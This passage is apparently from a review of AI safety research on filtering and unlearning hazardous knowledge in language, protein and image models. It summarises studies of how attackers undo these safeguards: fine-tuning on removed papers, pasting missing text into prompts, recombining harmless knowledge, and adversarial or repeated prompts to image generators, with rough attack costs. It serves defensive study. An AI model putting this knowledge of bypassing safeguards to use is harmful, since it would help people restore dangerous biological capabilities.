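That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the harder part, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and experts might find truly dangerous material even harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the quality of such a dataset affects the attack.

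A small part of the text may matter much more than the rest. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes fine-tuning the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP papers. Leaving out the 10 percent of tokens with the most estimated influence raised the loss on the biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent. A careful attacker might therefore succeed with less text, although this calculation started from the full dataset.

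### Supplying the text in the prompt

An attacker can also paste the missing information into the prompt without further training the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had kept facts about viruses out of the models, but they could still read a passage and answer questions about it.

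Circuit breaking did prevent this, because it disrupts the model's activity on hazardous text wherever the text comes from. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted both the supplied abstracts and example questions and answers placed in the prompt. The two defenses together worked against attackers who only fine-tuned the model or only supplied text, but no defense, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

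How much this matters depends on how hard the information is to find. As O'Brien and colleagues note, someone who can search for the right passage could read it without the model. The model helps more if the person can't understand the passage or needs to combine it with many others. The same weakness can be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can give vetted researchers a database of hazardous papers and offer everyone else the same model without the database.

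They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the biology score. They suspect that even incorrect biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

### Filtering single tokens

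If a news article about a war contains one sentence about a disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the sentence, or even a few words of it. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology and everything else.

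Their method needs a label for every token in the training data, which they produced as follows:

1. They took a finished language model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine.
2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then added neighboring tokens that triggered any of the features, so that the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter."
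3. Labeling the whole training set like this would have cost too much, so they used a sample to train a much smaller classifier. It takes into account the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

One version of the method leaves the medical tokens in the pretraining text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

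Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is 100-fold if a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. For the largest model, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

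The figure of 7,000 measures how far the model falls behind in pretraining, not how much work an attacker must do to catch up. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Token removal is clearly stronger than RMU by this measure.

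A model that knows no medicine might also be harder to control, because it may not recognize the medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

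They suggest that token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This explanation also implies a limit. In a separate test, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model answer questions about one subject and refuse questions about the other.

### Confining knowledge and then deleting it

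Both kinds of filter let a mislabeled passage into training like any other text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make such mistakes less harmful. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a form of gradient routing, in which a text's label determines which of the network's weights the text can change.

The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, say biology, and trains the model as follows:

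| Training text | Part of the network used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All of it | Only the reserved part |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | All of it | All of them |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. If all the biology knowledge was in those weights, it is now gone from the model, and the developer can publish what remains. The developer can also keep a copy with the reserved weights intact for trusted users.

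The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved part of the network, once it has learned some biology from labeled text, also helps predict unlabeled biology text. The unlabeled text therefore changes the reserved weights more than the others. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how large a change each kind of text would cause in each part of the network.

They tested it on 64-million-parameter models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training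 data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. In each block of the network, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. They then fine-tuned every model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

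| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the original training data, or about 137 million tokens. An attacker needs roughly two-thirds as much biology text to overcome filtering or gradient masking, and about a tenth as much to undo RMU. The first result is consistent with the model having to relearn most of the knowledge, while the second suggests that RMU had left most of it in the model.

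Gradient masking didn't slow relearning more than strict filtering did. It slowed relearning slightly more than the milder filter did, but some of that difference may be because the masked model was slightly weaker, since the later part of its relearning curve matched that of a filtered model whose training had stopped early. The main advantage of masking was that the model learned more about medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model, yet knew less biology than either filtered model. Training needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same general performance.

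Later work has tried gradient routing on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized computer code. Keeping or removing each module gives 16 combinations of knowledge from one training run, whereas filtering would require training 16 models.

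In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. With labels removed from half the data, deleting the module worked better than filtering. With complete labels, a simpler approach did about as well. It trains a model on filtered data and then adds each subject back in a small detachable set of weights.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to individual sources, such as one Wikipedia article. Each source gets its own random selection of neurons from a shared pool, and the model loses access to what it learned from a source when the software stops switching on that selection. The weights don't change, so someone with a copy of them could presumably switch the neurons back on. The method therefore suits a company that runs the model itself.

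*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The experiments applied routing while fine-tuning already pretrained models, so they don't show whether routing can keep knowledge out during pretraining at that size.

### Why relearning costs vary so much

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently compared several of these methods, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. Their document filter removed the 20 percent of the training data with the most medical content. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers they had to fine-tune each model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For each model, they used the fine-tuning settings that reached that level fastest.

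The table shows the results in thousands of tokens. RMU here came on top of document filtering.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 170 | 170 | 160 | 150 |
| Token filtering | 160 | 180 | 180 | 230 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 390 | 470 | 1,580 | 2,090 |

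The order of the methods fits Rathi and Radford's results, but the token counts are tiny. Undoing the document filter on the largest model took 100,000 tokens, whereas Shilov and colleagues needed at least 85 million on a model a quarter of the size.

The difference probably has a lot to do with what the attacker had to match. In Shilov and colleagues' study, the attacker had to match an unfiltered model on the kind of text it had already trained on, Wikipedia's biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, but the attacker had to match it on research papers. A model that fine-tunes on research papers can improve quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine.

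The amount of training an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as recovery, what text the attacker used, and how hard the researchers looked for a faster attack. Ratios between methods tested in the same study are more informative than token counts from different studies.

The last row of the table shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered text, they take one gradient ascent step that makes some of the deleted medical documents less likely. Relearning then took 3 times as much effort as with filtering alone in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest, with little loss in general performance.

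The extra resistance comes from the suppression steps, not a better filter, since the ordinary training text was the same as for filtering alone. These steps made the model worse at medicine than filtering alone did, and slower to relearn it. The advantage was less clear on medical exam questions, where the suppressed model and the token-filtered one performed equally well by the end of the attack. Even 2.1 million tokens is only a few hundred full-length papers, which an attacker could download in an afternoon.

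### Missed documents and discarded ones

According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. If the training data contains 1,000 hazardous documents, the classifier misses 20 and flags about 1,250 harmless ones.

Losing the harmless documents seems to have done little damage so far. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, takes the filtered models' good general performance as a sign that filtering is practical, and expects better filters to remove far less. But the general tests might not detect whether a model had become worse at, say, explaining how vaccines work.

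It is harder to know how much harm the 20 missed documents do. Models can learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

Lowering a poor classifier's threshold could compensate for its errors by removing more medical text, though it also removed more harmless text. A large enough model could still learn most other subjects from what was left. This approach uses more data and computing, and the more aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

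The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further obstacles, including the cost of checking huge datasets and the many languages used on the internet. A filter that searches for English keywords about a virus would miss a Chinese paper on it. Whether a document is harmful also depends on context, so even experts would disagree about which documents to remove.

### Do larger models need better filters?

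Several studies found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models with up to 5 billion. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

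"More effective" in these studies means that the filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, filtered models also got better with size at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though they improved 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model could therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be good enough at the subject to be dangerous. A developer who worries about misuse should care more about how capable the filtered model is than about how far behind it falls.

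Rathi and Radford worry that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few more in its prompt. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research that found the number of harmful documents needed to change a model's behavior stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, the filter has to become more accurate as the training data expands, because a fixed error rate would let more hazardous documents through.

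Labeling also gets harder. Rathi and Radford labeled their data using models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an unresolved question.

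The subject being filtered out may matter as much as the size of the model. Medicine and biology are broad subjects with their own vocabulary, which makes them fairly easy to separate from other text. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering has worked well for whole fields of science but not for narrower scientific topics. They doubt that it can separate skills as closely linked as attacking and defending computer networks.

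Filtering has also done little to stop models from being toxic or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents that a filter can find, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or obliging. This seems plausible, and it means that filtering's success with virology is only weak evidence that it can prevent bad behavior in general.

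### Filtering by developers

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company reused an earlier model's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was trained without that cut and did equally well on general tests. The two models also did about equally well on biology tests, so the cut had no clear effect.

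This is weak evidence against filtering, even though gpt-oss is far larger than any of the research models. Halving a large biology dataset still leaves a lot of biology text, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed every document with two or more suspicious terms. The comparison also tests only the halved datasets, because Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's training data had gone through the other filter. They conclude that attackers may not gain much from training gpt-oss on more biology text, which is mildly reassuring.

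In its own experiment, Anthropic used a classifier to score every document for hazardous content, removed those that scored too high, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. It has also supported the work on removable modules, but in July 2026 it wrote that none of its production models used them and that it wasn't sure any ever would.

Developers of biological models have gone further. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can fine-tune them. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored almost all the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was still only $47 to $79 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Databases of viral proteins are public, so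 an attacker wouldn't face the kind of data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues count on to protect language models.

Outsiders know less about the filters on commercial language models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that AI companies could easily afford this kind of filtering but reveal little about whether they do it, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. Casper and colleagues complain that published model descriptions often omit how much data the developer removed and how much compute the filter used. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the gpt-oss filter was too lenient or whether filtering works less well on a model of that size.

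## Unsafe behavior that returns without the removed data

Even if a filter removed every hazardous document from the training data, a model might still produce something hazardous by combining harmless things it had learned or by using information in a user's prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal can't, on its own, guarantee that a language model won't do what its developer forbids.

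### The argument from recombination

Their example is a model that has learned six simple features of animals: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. In this model, a cat is an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. If the developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly, the model still has the concepts of cats and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. A user can therefore explain that a tiger is a big striped cat and then ask about tigers.

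Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal and X is the forbidden questions, then

M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X).

In other words, with the right prompt the model answers the forbidden questions about as well as it did before. The argument has three premises:

1. Language models can learn from a prompt. Given a definition or a description of a task, they can use it without further training.
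2. Some harmful results can be put together from harmless pieces of knowledge.
3. Permitted tasks need the same pieces, so the developer has to leave them in the model.

In the paper's more serious example, a developer deletes all the training data that mentions bombs. A user then describes a substance with certain properties, without using the word "bomb", and a model that knows enough chemistry may work out how to make it. The paper reports no experiments, so its argument depends on its premises.

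Good evidence supports the premise about prompts when the prompt contains the missing facts, as when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstracts of biology papers. But a person who can supply the facts already has them. The bomb example is more worrying because the user only describes the goal and the model does the difficult part.

How much a model can do with unfamiliar material is less clear. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and tested whether they could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models did far worse than models trained on web pages, and their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes text by moving each letter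 five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Larger models did slightly better, so this ability may improve as models grow.

### Facts to look up and skills to work out

The premise about harmless pieces is true of tigers because a tiger, in the example, is just a combination of features. It is false for a stranger's birth year, which nobody can work out from other facts, so a model can know the year only if it has come across it.

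*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar difference when it estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each factual question depended on mostly different documents, which often contained the answer. Math problems of the same type tended to depend on the same documents, many of which demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or code. A filter can therefore remove a fact by removing the few documents that state it, but to remove a skill it might have to remove every document that teaches the method, including those about harmless subjects.

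Models trained only on old text show how hard it is to derive facts missing from the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models were worse at predicting descriptions of events from around their cutoff dates onward. The researchers treated recall of a later event as a sign that modern text had leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues had the same problem with their largest model, which had learned about the United Nations, founded in 1945, from later documents that their filter missed.

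Some missing facts, unlike a birth year, can be inferred from other training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. They did this without examples in the prompt or written reasoning beforehand. A fact that a filter deleted may therefore still be implicit in the documents it kept.

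*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) casts more doubt on whether models can combine facts from their training into new ones. Both papers are old for this field, and many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them another way to combine facts.

### Rebuilding a forgotten algorithm

Researchers have begun to include this possibility in their definitions of unlearning. *REDaCT* (2026) requires that a reasoning model neither reveal the forgotten information nor reconstruct it while reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes tests based on rules of logic. For example, a model that knows that p implies q and that q implies r can still deduce that p implies r after being made to forget it.

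Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could rebuild algorithms they had lost. They chose 20 well-known algorithms, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For each one, they trained a model to give readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the model programming problems that required an equally fast method to meet the time limit. The model could run code, and when a solution failed, it received comments from a second copy of itself.

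The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, at least one model rebuilt 11 of the algorithms, and no model rebuilt the other nine. The models did much better on easier algorithms, recovering 11 of the 12 rated 2 or 3 on a programming site's difficulty scale and none of the six rated 4 to 7. The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one trained to reason at length succeeded far more often. Some of that gap may have existed before unlearning, since the other model already struggled with some of the problems.

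Some of the successes probably came from memory. When Zhao and colleagues asked the models directly about Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, 18 to 28 percent of the answers still revealed some knowledge of it. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and only prevented the models from writing an algorithm's name. This lowered the success rate by an average of 23 percentage points, which suggests that models often recall a solution by its name instead of deriving it. The researchers therefore treat their results as a rough upper limit on how often these models could invent the algorithms.

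A developer worried about misuse has the same problem whether a forbidden skill comes back through memory or reasoning. The hints matter more, because an attacker who knows the general approach could provide them. These models are small, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would do the same, so the nine failures are weak evidence that a leading model couldn't rebuild a skill of similar difficulty.

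### No Safe Dose

Image generation is an obvious place to look for recombination, because a model can draw a scene it has never seen by combining objects it has seen. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They used LlavaGuard, an image safety classifier, to label both the training images and the generated ones. The unsafe label covered nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate, weapons and self-harm.

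Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to produce unsafe images. Many of the adversarial prompts came from image-sharing sites, so they partly reflect what real users ask for. The table shows the percentage of images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe for each of the four models trained on about 8 million images.

| Unsafe share of training data | All prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
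|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, but only in response to adversarial prompts. The effect also leveled off, since nearly doubling the share of unsafe data from 5 to 9.6 percent raised the rate of unsafe pictures by less than one point.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million raised the rate of unsafe output from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Training for twice as long on a dataset with 0.6 percent unsafe images doubled the model's exposure to them but left the rate almost unchanged. Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality, so it is worth doing.

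However, the model trained without any images labeled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures for nearly one in five adversarial prompts. A model three times as large did so about as often. Friedrich and colleagues then changed the filter, the source of the images and the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator.

| Change to the 0% model | Unsafe images, all prompts |
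|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Keep only images that four different judges call safe | 13.6% |
| Train on real web images instead of AI-generated ones | 23.1% |
| Use SafeCLIP, a text encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts | 9.6% |
| Fine-tune on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe images | 25.3% |

SafeCLIP, a modified version of the encoder CLIP, gave a rate of 14.7 percent, so about five of the seven points it gained came from its safety training. Filtering the images could not remove what the encoder had learned from other data before this experiment.

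Fine-tuning on safe images raised the filtered model's rate by 8.7 points. The rate rose by only 4.4 to 6.0 points for the models trained on about 8 million images that included unsafe ones. The filtered model was still the safest afterward. Fine-tuning also restored celebrities and objects that had been erased from finished image models, but those models had originally learned to draw them. Here the filter had removed nearly all the unsafe images before training, so there was much less to restore. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model simply draws more realistic pictures, which makes unsafe content easier to recognize.

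### Recombination or misjudgment?

Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining 13 to 23 percent to recombination, in which the model composes unsafe scenes from individually safe images. They infer this mainly by ruling out other explanations, some of which are harder to rule out than they suggest.

One possible explanation is that the filter missed some unsafe images. At least two of the other three judges flagged 1.0 percent of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. The researchers consider this far too little to explain the result. But in their own experiment, a dataset with 1.2 percent unsafe images raised the output rate by four points, so the missed images might account for three or four points, about as much as the stricter filter removed.

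Chance could also explain that drop. When the researchers retrained the 0 percent model several times, changing only the random numbers used in training and in generating images, the rate varied from 11.4 to 20.1 percent. A fall from 16.6 to 13.6 percent is well within this range, while the results for SafeCLIP and for real images are outside it. The table of these results may contain an error, however, because for both models tested this way, the figures for the first training run exactly match those for the first set of generated images.

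The judges also make mistakes. LlavaGuard flagged about 1 percent of images from ordinary prompts, which Friedrich and colleagues regard as noise. Its error rate is probably higher for adversarial prompts, because they produce more borderline images. The four judges flagged between 9.2 and 19.3 percent of the same images from the 0 percent model, though some of that disagreement is about what should count as unsafe rather than error.

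Partly trained models provide a stronger reason for doubt. After a quarter of the 0 percent model's training, LlavaGuard rated 33.5 percent of its images unsafe, about twice the final rate. LlavaGuard was probably reacting to distorted bodies and faces, since the model is unlikely to have been better at composing unsafe scenes before it had learned to draw properly. Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model for too long and the judge flagged the damaged images as unsafe.

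Differences between the categories support the recombination explanation. Sexual content and nudity increased steadily with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm did not. A model needs training images of naked bodies to draw them well, but it can show one person humiliating another by combining ordinary people, clothes and gestures. The text encoder might also explain this pattern, since it supplies the meaning of words like "humiliate."

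To test the encoder's role, the researchers removed the direction in its output that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. The rate did not fall, but the encoder may still contribute. The experiments with LEACE showed that removing one linear direction can leave a concept recoverable, and replacing the whole encoder with SafeCLIP did lower the rate.

The most lenient judges still flagged 9.2 percent of the 0 percent model's images, so it probably produces some unsafe ones. We don't know how many of them come from recombination. If people checked a few hundred of the flagged images, they could at least measure how often the judges were wrong.

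Whatever its cause, the remaining risk grows with repeated attempts, because someone who wants an unsafe image can keep trying until one appears. The researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each through the 0 percent model. About 16 percent of the images were unsafe, but roughly 43 percent of the prompts produced an unsafe image at least once. Only 2 percent of the prompts did so every time.

### Why filtered language models stayed near chance

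O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored no better than chance on the version of the biology test that hid the answer choices, while the image models kept well over half of their unsafe output. Part of the difference comes from how the tests are scored. To get one biology question right, a model has to identify the mutations that appeared in a particular influenza experiment, and only a few documents contain that answer. In the image tests, any picture that fits a broad category counts as unsafe, and a model can draw such a picture in many ways.

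The two results are therefore more consistent than they seem. In the image experiment, filtering worked best for the categories that depend most on specific visual knowledge. In language models, it has worked well for scientific facts and poorly for toxicity, which a model can produce from ordinary words.

The biology result also doesn't show that a stronger model would be unable to derive a dangerous method. Scores near chance show that O'Brien and colleagues' models lacked the facts, but those models were fairly small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. Another question in the same benchmark asks for a difficulty in engineering large viruses and a possible solution. A capable model with good general knowledge of virology might work out an answer without having read one.

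### When good uses need the same knowledge

The premise that permitted tasks need the same pieces is the hardest to assess, because it depends on the subject. It holds in the animal example, where the developer can't delete "striped" without losing zebras or "cat" without losing cats. But suppose tigers also had to roar and no permitted animal did. Deleting "roar" would then remove tigers without losing any permitted animal, though tigers could return if a user explained what roaring was.

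Removal works best when every route to the harmful result requires information that no permitted task needs and that an attacker can't easily find or derive. An exact laboratory detail may meet these conditions. General chemistry doesn't, because removing enough of it to stop a model from designing an explosive would probably also stop the model from helping students with their homework. The knowledge needed to attack and defend computer networks overlaps even more, since a defender has to understand an attack to stop it.

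The same conflict can arise inside the model, which may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes resisted malicious prompts less well, after safety training, than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers who ran them suggested that a model has to know what harm looks like. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies such as toxicity but not to precise scientific knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results fit that distinction, since their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than their unfiltered one.

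Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter users' questions and models' answers. They acknowledge that these filters also have limits, partly because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. Developers could instead teach the model which subjects are off limits, but they would have to foresee the dangerous ones, and an attacker might still split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers. A refusal can also give information away, because a user who sees a model explain nine chemical recipes and decline the tenth learns which one to look up.

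A developer can always remove more general knowledge to make a harmful result harder to derive. But it is difficult to predict which conclusions a model could draw from what remains, so nobody can say in advance how much they would need to remove. Each further deletion also makes the model less useful to the students, doctors and network defenders who use it for good purposes.
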